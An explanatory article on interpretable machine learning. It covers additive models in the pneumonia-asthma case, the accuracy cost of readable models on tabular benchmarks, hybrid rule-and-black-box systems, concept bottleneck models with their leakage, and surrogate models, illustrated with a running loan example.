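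Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. If hospitals had used a model that learned this pattern to decide whom to admit, they could have sent home patients with asthma who needed that care to survive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simple additive model in which each input's curve is a straight line.

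Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied modern additive models to one of the project's data sets. The data set had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

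| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost (ordinary boosted trees) | 0.8493 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 |

The program chose 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the best model had 56 terms. The differences in AUC are small, and one data set isn't enough to establish how much less accurate readable models usually are. But here the researchers got a model they could inspect without giving up any accuracy.

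The asthma pattern was still there, but it now had its own graph. Caruana and colleagues wrote that an expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Deleting a term doesn't shift the average score, because the program centres every term on zero. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the original project hadn't noticed. They suspected the same cause as for asthma and recommended investigating both.

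Finding the error is easier than knowing the right correction. Setting the asthma term to zero removes its effect on the prediction, but doctors believe asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, makes a similar edit and calls it conservative. The records contain too few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care to estimate a better value. A corrected model might even score slightly worse on the test data, because patients with asthma did die less often in it.

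*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair: adding a feature related to the care patients received and retraining the model. The new feature could then account for the benefit of treatment, leaving the asthma term to show the danger of the disease. The hospital would have to assume a standard level of care for each new patient, since treatment comes after the prediction. This repair addresses what *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) identifies as the underlying mistake. The hospital wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone got the same care, but it had records of who died after unequal care. A readable model can expose such a mistake, but recognising it takes medical knowledge.

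### When a simple form is still hard to understand

Some models have a simple form but too many terms to read easily. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model, with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Any one prediction was still fairly easy to explain, because the software could list the terms that mattered most for that patient. But an auditor who spent one minute on each term's graph would need more than 74 hours to check the whole model. She could start with the most important terms, but a dangerous term that affects only a few patients might be far down the list.

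Correlated features cause trouble even in small models. If the people who had moved house were exactly those who had missed a payment, M and R would be equal in every record, and these contributions would all fit equally well:

- 0.20M
- 0.20R
- 0.10M + 0.10R
- 0.50M − 0.30R

The last one makes moving house look like a way to reduce your risk. An explainable boosting machine would settle near the third, because its small corrections alternate between the two features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says this alternation reduces the effects of correlation. It prevents the order of the features from determining which one gets the credit, but an even split isn't evidence that both features matter.

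In the readmission model, for example, one patient's four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 and in the last 3. A stay last month counts towards all four. Together, the four counts roughly tripled the patient's odds of returning, but how the program divided this effect among them means very little.

Correlation can also leave a developer with several good models that disagree. Liu and colleagues show two scorecards for the risk that a breast lesion is cancerous, fitted to the same data and with almost equal test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. For a 62-year-old woman whose lesion is oval with a well-defined edge, the first card subtracts 2 points for the oval shape and gives a risk of 13.8%. The second has no item for an oval shape and gives 21.9%. Telling her that the oval shape lowered her risk would accurately explain the first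 card's result but not the second's, so she shouldn't take it as a medical fact.

Finally, the meaning of a feature can be unclear. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A reader who took the graph literally would conclude that a heart rate of 0 was fairly safe. More generally, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) cautions that an expert may be unable to justify an additive model's terms from knowledge of the field, even when the terms are easy to see.

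A lender could run into this problem by trying to simplify its model. If it replaced the debt feature with a secret score from a credit reference agency, the formula would be just as short, but the applicant would not know how to change the number that got her refused.

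## How much accuracy a simple model costs

A lender that replaces a black box with a readable model may get worse predictions, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He rated random forests among the best predictors of the time but also among the hardest models to read. Rudin, who argues for interpretable models, disputes this for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as income or the number of missed payments. She reports that simple models often do about as well as neural networks or boosted trees when such data is properly prepared. She also criticises a graph in DARPA's 2016 call that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose, because the graph was not based on data.

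A flexible learning program can produce any model that a more restricted one can, so with unlimited data it should never do worse. With limited data, it may also fit chance patterns in the training data, and the restricted program can then be more accurate, so logic alone can't settle which will do better.

Rudin also argues that people who can read a model notice faults in the data and correct them, which makes the next version better. This seems right, but the improvement may not show up in a test score, as with the asthma correction in the pneumonia model.

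### Why a simple model may be among the best

Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible. The two breast-lesion scorecards are examples of such models.

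Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, used this to argue for simplicity. If a large share of the models in a large class are in the Rashomon set, and every complex model in the class has a simple one close to it, then at least one of these good models is probably simple.

Both conditions matter. If only a tiny share of the models in the class predict well, there may be no simple model among them. The argument also doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, and the share is usually too hard to compute for realistic classes. Semenova and colleagues instead suggest searching for a simple model when several different learning methods get similar scores. Scores can be similar for other reasons, so this is only a hint.

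Noisy data makes the conditions easier to meet, and the loan example shows one reason. Missed payments and high debt divide applicants into four groups, so there are 16 possible rules for granting and refusing loans. Suppose the predicted risks are right, and call a decision correct if the lender grants a loan to someone who repays or refuses someone who would default. These are the four best rules:

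| Rule | Correct decisions per 1,000, on average |
|---|---|
| Refuse people with both a missed payment and high debt | 882.5 |
| Grant everyone | 872.5 |
| Refuse everyone with a missed payment | 807.5 |
| Refuse only people with a missed payment and low debt | 797.5 |

With a tolerance of 4 percentage points, or 40 decisions, the Rashomon set contains the first two rules. If a quarter of the recorded outcomes are wrong at random, each wrong record makes a correct decision look like a mistake or a mistake look correct, which halves every gap in measured accuracy. The third rule's gap from the best falls from 7.5 points to 3.75, so it joins the set. The lender could then ask a single question about missed payments and seem to lose little accuracy.

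That kind of noise only hides the loss of accuracy, because the third rule would still make 75 more wrong decisions per 1,000 real applicants. But when the noise comes from events that nothing in the application could have predicted, such as people defaulting because they lose their jobs after getting the loan, a complex model has less accuracy to gain.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another route to simpler models, through the developer's choices. Noise makes a model's score vary more from sample to sample, and complex models then do much worse on new data than on their training data. A developer who checks for this will choose a simpler class of models, and good models tend to make up a larger share of a simpler class. The argument therefore applies better to lending, healthcare and criminal justice, where outcomes are hard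 to predict, than to tasks with a clear right answer.

### Two features against a commercial tool

The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared how well COMPAS and simple models predicted who would be arrested again within two years, using the records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida.

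| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression with age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression with seven features | 66.6% |
| Support vector machine (a more flexible method) with seven features | 65.2% |

About 45% of the defendants were arrested again, so a model that predicted no new arrests would have been right about 55% of the time. All four models improved on that by a similar, modest amount. According to the Rashomon argument, a simple model should do well in this situation.

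The comparison with COMPAS is better evidence about secrecy than about complexity. The company keeps the formula secret, but it replied to the study that the risk score uses only six inputs, so COMPAS may be a fairly simple model. The support vector machine is a better test of complexity, and it was no more accurate than the simple model. But it used only seven features, and a flexible model might be more accurate with more detailed records.

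### Comparisons across many data sets

We can't tell from one court's records how much accuracy readable models lose in general. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 data sets. They searched for good settings for every method and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues call this strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. The finding means that accuracy doesn't always require a black box, but additive models could still be slightly less accurate on average.

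Billa and colleagues' own study is larger, but it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a simple model because it includes no black boxes. It covers 216 data sets and 16 interpretable methods, nine for regression (predicting a quantity) and seven for classification (predicting a category). On regression, explainable boosting machines usually ranked near the top, along with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a mathematical formula. On classification, no method led consistently, and the properties of a data set were little help in predicting which would do best. A lender, whose task is classification, should therefore try several readable models before concluding that readability means a large loss of accuracy.

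For a direct comparison with black boxes, the best current source is TabArena, a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, described how they chose its 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates and launched it with 16 models, including the explainable boosting machine. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model's rating depends on how often it beats the others, and the expected share of wins for model A against model B is

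1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. The scale gives 1,000 points to a random forest with default settings.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full leaderboard in an October 2026 report on their own model. These are some of its ratings:

| Model | 38 classification data sets | 13 regression data sets | All 51 |
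|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the overall leader | 1,920 | 2,395 | 1,957 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 1,515 | 1,411 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 1,150 | 1,254 |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 435 | 988 |

The last three are ratings after tuning and averaging several versions. The explainable boosting machine ranks 58th of 99 entries. Among only the 16 models from the 2025 launch, each in its best form, it ranks 11th on these newer ratings.

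LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 66% of comparisons in classification and 89% in regression, although the regression figure is rather uncertain because it is based on only 13 data sets. The explainable boosting machine therefore does best among readable models on regression, where it is also furthest behind black boxes. The choice of readable model matters a lot, since the linear model is over 700 points below the explainable boosting machine on regression.

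Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so it can make a small difference look large. Cheng and colleagues' table also gives each model's "improvability", the average percentage by which its error would have to fall to match the best entry on each data set. Improvability is 20.6% for the explainable boosting machine, 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for the leader. Very roughly, LightGBM's error is 4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's, and the leader's is 17% lower. If a readable model were wrong in 10% of cases, reductions of that size would lower the error rate by 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points.

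The leader is a tabular foundation model, a kind of neural network that did not exist when Rudin first made her argument. Developers train such a model once, usually on artificial tables. It then uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of the rest, without further training. Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that these models were strongest on small data sets, but they now hold all the top places on the leaderboard. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that by 16 November the leaderboard had 109 entries and a new leader, at 1,998. The accuracy lost by choosing an additive model has therefore probably grown, even if additive models have not become less accurate.

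TabArena's ratings may slightly overstate how well a single explainable boosting machine performs, because its standard procedure averages the predictions of several fitted copies. Each copy adds log odds, but an average of their probabilities is not additive, so a lender that wants one set of curves to read might get slightly lower accuracy. TabArena also launched without any single trees, rule lists or scorecards, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the simplest models lose.

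### Models that are only partly readable

Several recent designs aim for the accuracy of a black box by making only part of the calculation readable. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts with a neural network and adds a sparse autoencoder. This second, small network re-expresses the first one's internal signals as a longer list of learned features, few of which are active at once. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A separate program gives each feature a meaning by looking for a short rule that describes the training cases that activate it most, such as "unmarried, under 35 and with fewer than 12 years of education".

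Their results also include fully readable models. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each category, then averages across categories. A perfect score is 1.

| Data set | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
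| Phases of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Type of forest | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |

On the small credit data set, logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost, as Rudin would expect. On the gesture data set, the better of the two fully readable models scores 0.19 below XGBoost. XNNTab closes almost all of that gap, but on the forest data set it still scores 0.064 below XGBoost. Simple models can therefore be much less accurate on structured data too, especially when there are many cases and the pattern is complicated.

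Elhadri and colleagues class XNNTab as fully interpretable, which seems too generous. The weighted sum is exact, but they acknowledge that the program finds the rules explaining the summed features only after training, and can't find one for every feature. The rules are also often incomplete. For example, the one about unmarried people under 35 covers only 56% of the cases that strongly activate its feature. A forest prediction also has 115 active features on average, too many for anyone to take in.

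*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes a different part of the model readable. Its method, KernelICL, replaces the last stage of TabICL, a tabular foundation model, with a weighted average of past outcomes. If the past cases that count as similar to a loan applicant have a weighted default rate of 40%, her predicted risk is 40%. On 55 data sets, KernelICL was right 82.88% of the time, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model and 83.33% for the usual version of TabICL, which averages 32 runs.

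The loss of accuracy is this small when KernelICL spreads its weights widely, typically as widely as if it gave equal weight to 29% of the training cases, which would be 290 past borrowers for a lender with 1,000. Limiting the average to five cases makes it easy to inspect but lowers accuracy to 81.28%. Even then, the network that determines which cases are similar remains a black box. An applicant told that four of the five borrowers most like her defaulted would still not know what to change.

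*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, which does give a contribution for each feature. It uses a foundation model to find similar past cases and then fits a linear formula for the applicant. Over 386 evaluations, it was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, a newer version of TabICL, and it beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, in 266. But every applicant gets her own formula. A change of address could affect her result even with no weight in that formula, because it might alter which past cases the foundation model selects. The lender's auditor would still need a fully readable model, and the small accuracy gaps of KernelICL and TICL³ don't show how much accuracy the lender would lose by using one.

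### Images and text

Rudin's claim about structured data depends on columns that already mean something. A pixel means almost nothing alone, so a model has to build features such as edges and shapes to recognise images accurately. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared models on 10,000 handwritten digits. A linear model, which gives each pixel a fixed weight for each digit, got 12% wrong. A neural network called LeNet-5 got less than 1% wrong, and later networks reduced this to about 0.2%. The linear model was not easy to read either, because it had 7,850 adjustable numbers.

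Text poses the same problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a language model itself more readable. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest connection strengths and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one connection in a thousand remained, so each unit had only a few connections to trace.

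They then chose simple tasks and removed parts of the model until only the smallest working piece, or circuit, remained. One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. In this circuit, one early unit responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

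The researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a given size, making the connections sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero connections. The tasks were also very simple, such as closing a quotation, and understanding how a model does that is much easier than understanding how it would assess a letter from a loan applicant.

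### Measuring the cost on your own data

To find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model on its own applicants, a lender has to train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them. It can't work this out from any of these figures.

Both models need the same effort at tuning, which means trying different settings. In TabArena, the explainable boosting machine has a rating of 1,192 with default settings and LightGBM has 1,184, so the readable model seems to lose no accuracy. After tuning and averaging, their ratings are 1,254 and 1,411. A developer who tunes only the favoured model can therefore bias the comparison towards it. TabArena tries up to 200 random settings for most models, and a lender could likewise give each model the same number of attempts. The lender should choose the settings on one part of the data and keep the test cases for a single comparison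 at the end.

Next comes the question of chance. For a model with accuracy p on n test cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points either way. If the black box scores 91% and the readable model 90%, the gap may be due to chance.

The lender can get a sharper answer by comparing the models case by case, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Let b be the number of cases that only the black box gets right, and c the number that only the readable model gets right. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its margin is

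1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The same one-point gap on 1,000 cases can then mean different things:

| Only the black box is right | Only the readable model is right | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 point | ±0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 point | ±1.1 |
| 60 | 50 | 1 point | ±2.1 |

Only the first row shows a gap clearly larger than chance would explain. In the third row, the readable model could still be as much as 3 points less accurate. The lender should decide beforehand how much loss of accuracy it would accept and check that the top of the range is below that limit. If the range is too wide, the lender needs more test cases.

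Finally, the lender should count the people affected by each kind of mistake, because accuracy weights all mistakes equally. Suppose it replaced its loan formula with the purely additive fit on plain risks, which refuses everyone with a missed payment (the third of the four rules for granting loans). Accuracy would fall from 88.25% to 80.75%. For every 1,000 applicants, the lender would on average refuse 112.5 more people who would have repaid, and 37.5 fewer borrowers would default.

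The limit of 0.30 is right if a repaid loan earns £300 and a default costs £700. On those figures, the lender loses £33,750 in earnings and saves £26,250 in defaults, so its profit falls by £7,500, or 4% of the original £187,500. The lender might accept that, but its accounts don't include the harm to the people it wrongly refuses. Both the loss and the harm are avoidable in this case, because adding the pair term, or using the scorecard that adds log odds, restores all the original decisions. It makes sense to try another readable form before going back to a black box.

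## Combining a simple model with a complex one

If no readable model is accurate enough on its own, the lender can combine one with a black box. The four main ways to do this differ in which part makes the decision.

| Arrangement | What makes the decision | What people can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Readable rules for the cases they cover, a black box for the rest | The full reason for each covered case | Every other case |
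| Staged system | A second model, using the output of a first network | The output in the middle, such as a map of the eye | How the network produced that output, and often the second model too |
| Surrogate | The black box | A simple imitation of the black box | The black box itself |
| Readable model built with a language model's help | The readable model | The whole model | Why the language model made its suggestions |

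### Routing easy cases to readable rules

In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) start with a trained black box and look for rules that can replace it on some cases. The black box then predicts only the new cases that no rule covers. The training program needs only the black box's predictions and the true outcomes, so a lender could add rules to a product whose supplier keeps the formula secret.

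The program looks for the rules that minimise

error + α₁ × number of conditions − α₂ × coverage

Error is the share of cases that the whole system gets wrong. A condition is a single test, such as "no missed payment", and coverage is the share of cases that the rules decide. The developer chooses α₁, the extra error she would accept to save one condition, and α₂, the extra error she would accept to go from no coverage to full coverage. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, minimise nearly the same thing:

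error + λ × number of rules + β × (1 − coverage)

They count whole rules instead of conditions, and penalise the uncovered cases instead of rewarding the covered ones.

Suppose the lender's formula is hidden inside a black box. The rule "no missed payment, grant" makes the same decision as the black box on 800 of the 1,000 applications. The other 200 applicants get no readable reason. To see which rules Wang and Lin's formula would favour, suppose also that α₁ is 0.01, α₂ is 0.1 and the predicted risks are right. With those risks, the black box alone makes the wrong decision in 11.75% of cases.

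| Readable rules | Error | Conditions | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1175 | 0 | 0 | 0.1175 |
| Grant if no missed payment | 0.1175 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0475 |
| Grant if no missed payment; grant if low debt | 0.1175 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.0425 |
| The same two rules, then refuse if missed payment | 0.1175 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.0475 |
| Grant if no missed payment; refuse if missed payment | 0.1925 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.1125 |

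The third row has the lowest total. It leaves only 50 people to the black box, but they are all the people the lender refuses. Covering them would take one more condition, which would add 0.01 to the total, while the extra coverage would lower it by only 0.005. A lender could therefore truthfully advertise 95% coverage even though no readable rule explains any of its refusals.

This can happen with real data too. One of Wang and Lin's hybrids uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Two rules cover 71.6% of the test cases, and the hybrid is right 85.0% of the time, compared with 85.6% for its black box alone. But both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. A developer should report coverage separately for each decision, and a lender should set its minimum coverage for refusals.

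Readable rules are also easier to challenge. One of the two census rules predicts a low income for people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains, work less than 40 hours a week and are not married to a civilian. If a lender used a rule like this, its auditor would immediately see that the rule used marital status and could ask whether it should.

### How accuracy changes with coverage

Wang and Lin varied α₁ and α₂ to draw curves of accuracy against coverage, from the black box alone at 0% coverage to the readable model alone at 100%. They compared the results with ordinary trees and rule models limited to fewer than 30 leaves or rules.

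| Prediction | Best black box | Best tree or rule model | What happens as coverage rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (census) | 86.2% | 85.0% | Accuracy hardly changes up to about 50% coverage |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | Accuracy rises slightly up to about 80%, then drops quickly |
| Accepting a coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | Accuracy falls steadily |
| Being frisked by police | 70.2% | 67.9% | Accuracy falls steadily |

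Routing therefore loses little accuracy when many cases are easy, as in the first two data sets. The coupon data seems to have no large group of easy cases, so the lender would lose accuracy with each increase in coverage.

Ferry and colleagues got better results on the same census data, where their rules could cover about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy. They found the same on employment records for 203,358 people in Texas. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, adding a few rules made the system more accurate than the black box alone. In one example, three rules covered 42.7% of the test cases, and the whole system was right 68.1% of the time. The rules predict that people aged 30 or over with at most three earlier crimes won't reoffend, and that people between 24 and 30 with more than five will. Short rules like these are less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

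Better search may explain part of the improvement on the census data. Earlier programs made random changes to the rules and kept the ones that helped, so two runs with the same settings could end with very different coverage. With one such program, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage on the COMPAS data had to accept about 75% in half of the runs. Ferry and colleagues' HybridCORELS lets the developer set a minimum coverage and can prove that no better list can be built from the candidate rules.

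HybridCORELS can also fit the rules before the black box. It then trains the black box mainly on the leftover cases, for example by weighting mistakes on them about 2.7 times as heavily as other mistakes. This kind of weighting raised the black box's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 percentage points. But the rules can then no longer correct the black box's known mistakes, which they can do when the black box is trained first.

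The system can record which rule decided each case, so the lender can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. If people without missed payments start to default more often, for example, the lender will know which rule to change. For cases the rules don't decide, the lender has only the black box's output. Wang and Lin suggest using a separate explanation method for these cases, and Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could check the decisions. Both are easier when fewer cases are left to the black box.

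### A step in the middle that people can check

An image has no columns such as "missed payment" for a rule to use. A staged system first turns the image into something more meaningful, then makes the decision from that. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes how Moorfields Eye Hospital and the AI company DeepMind built a retinal system that works this way.

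The first network labels each point of a three-dimensional scan as one of 15 types of tissue, disease or image fault. The team trained it on 877 scans and, to save labour, labelled only about 3 of the 128 slices in each. The second network learned from the first network's maps of 14,884 scans with confirmed diagnoses, and it also recommends how urgently to refer the patient.

On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they saw only the scans, but the difference is too small to show that the system was better. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral. The team also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, and it had the same error rate, so making the map did not reduce accuracy here.

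When the team tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, the system got 46.6% of 116 referrals wrong. The team could see the cause in the maps, which a network without the middle step would not have produced. The first network had labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of the retina, and its five separately trained copies produced five very different maps. After the team labelled 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only the first network, the error rate fell to 3.4%, or four patients.

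Faults in the second network are harder to diagnose. A doctor who sees a correct map next to a wrong referral can tell that they conflict, but not how the network got from the map to the referral.

### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) puts a short list of concepts between the input and the prediction. A concept is a fact that experts already use, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. One network scores each concept, and a second part of the model predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. The training data must include the right value of every concept as well as the right answer.

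Developers can train the two parts separately, or train the first and then fit the second to its scores. They can also train both together by minimising

prediction loss + λ × concept loss

A large λ forces the scores to match the human labels, while a small λ lets them differ if that improves the prediction.

Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on two tasks. One was to grade knee x-rays from 0 to 3 using 10 concepts, and the other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. For the knee task, the table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a mistake but gives extra weight to large ones.

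| Training method | Knee grade: typical error | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Each part separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| First part, then the second on its scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both parts together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network with no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not increase the error on the x-rays, but it raised the error rate on the birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. Concepts did help when the researchers changed the backgrounds of the photographs, pasting each species onto one type of background for training and another for testing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. A concept such as wing colour applies to many species, and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes it harder for a network to confuse the concept with the background.

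The main attraction of this design is that a doctor can correct a wrong concept score and get a new prediction. Replacing two of the ten knee scores with the right values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But no doctors took part in this experiment, and the researchers simulated the corrections by filling in the recorded labels. For the birds, they also assumed that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike, and they call those results optimistic.

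Corrections don't always help. In a knee model trained with a small λ, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the researchers replaced the small neural network in the second part of the knee model with a weighted sum, although this simpler version had been about as accurate before any corrections. They could not explain why. A hospital that wants both a readable second part and useful corrections should therefore test them together.

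### Hidden information in concept scores

Correcting a concept's score can backfire when the scores carry information about something other than the concepts they are named after, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a network reads applicants' letters and scores "missed payment" between 0 and 1. Among people who have missed a payment, it gives 0.90 to those who haven't moved and 0.91 to those who have. A credit officer would take both scores to mean yes. But if the second part refuses everyone with a score of 0.905 or more, it is refusing people for moving. If the officer "corrects" a score of 0.90 to 1, the model will refuse an applicant it would not otherwise have refused.

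*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, task leakage, as

I(predicted concept; outcome) > I(true concept; outcome)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If people who move default more often, the network's score predicts default better than the missed payment alone, so there is leakage. Scores can also leak information about each other. Some designs also give the second part a direct connection to the original input. Koh and colleagues point out that you then can't cleanly correct a single concept, because the same information may still reach the prediction through that connection.

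Researchers have started to measure leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure based on mutual information and tested it mostly on artificial data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage for four designs, where 0 means none. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't explain the prediction. The figures come from a single training run of each design, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

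One remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before making the prediction, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard concept bottleneck. In the loan example, 0.90 and 0.91 both become 1, and the information about moving disappears. Rounding also removes real uncertainty about the concept, because a score of 0.51 then counts the same as 0.99.

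Someone can easily notice a wrong concept score by comparing it with the x-ray or letter. Leakage is much harder to notice because the scores look right and the predictions may even be more accurate. A developer can check for leakage by replacing the scores with the true concept values on held-out test data. If the predictions get worse, the scores probably don't mean what their names suggest.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

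Labelling every concept by hand is expensive, and language models can now do much of that work for text. Text Bottleneck Models (2024) used GPT-4 to find the concepts in a text without human labels. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives as the concepts for recognising hate speech and replies that oppose it. Earlier concept lists mixed topics, such as personal threats, with features of style, such as sarcasm. Adjectives all have the same format, and a person can easily check whether a word like "hostile" fits a message, but can't see how the language model arrived at its score for that word.

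More recent designs put the concepts inside the language model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a model that learns its own concepts at several of its layers and uses summaries of them to make the prediction. Nobody has to list every useful concept in advance, but people have to work out afterwards what each learned concept means, and they may get it wrong.

Steerling, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), has a bottleneck of more than 100,000 concepts, which its developers hope to expand to millions. A long list can capture more of a text's meaning than 10 or 112 concepts can. But as with the 4,456-term readmission model, checking the whole list is much harder than looking up the main concepts behind one output. A long list may also leave more places for information to leak.

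### Imitating a black box with a surrogate

A surrogate model imitates a black box but has no part in the decision. To make one, the developer collects many cases, records the black box's output for each, and trains a decision tree or another simple model to predict those outputs instead of the true outcomes. Ferry and colleagues cite an early example, Trepan, which extracted trees from neural networks in 1995. A global surrogate like this imitates the black box on all cases, whereas a local one, such as LIME, imitates it only around a single case.

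The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, its rate of agreement with the black box:

fidelity = cases where both give the same output / all cases

If a surrogate has 95% fidelity, then for one case in twenty it explains a decision that the black box did not make. For 1,000 applicants, that is 50 explanations of the wrong decision. The loan model shows how badly these can fall:

| Surrogate for the loan model | Fidelity, all 1,000 applicants | Fidelity, the 50 refused |
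|---|---|---|
| Grant everyone | 95% | 0% |
| Refuse everyone with a missed payment | 85% | 100% |
| Refuse people with both a missed payment and high debt | 100% | 100% |

The surrogate rule "grant everyone" reaches 95% fidelity but gives no reasons for refusals, which are the decisions that need them. The lender would notice this because it knows whom it refused, but it couldn't get the missing reasons from the surrogate. It should measure fidelity separately for grants and refusals before relying on a surrogate.

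A surrogate can also make the same decision as the black box for a different reason. If the applicants who had moved were exactly those who had missed a payment, a surrogate could use the move instead of the missed payment and have 100% fidelity, but every refusal letter based on it would give the wrong reason. So with 95% fidelity, at least one explanation in twenty is wrong, and possibly many more.

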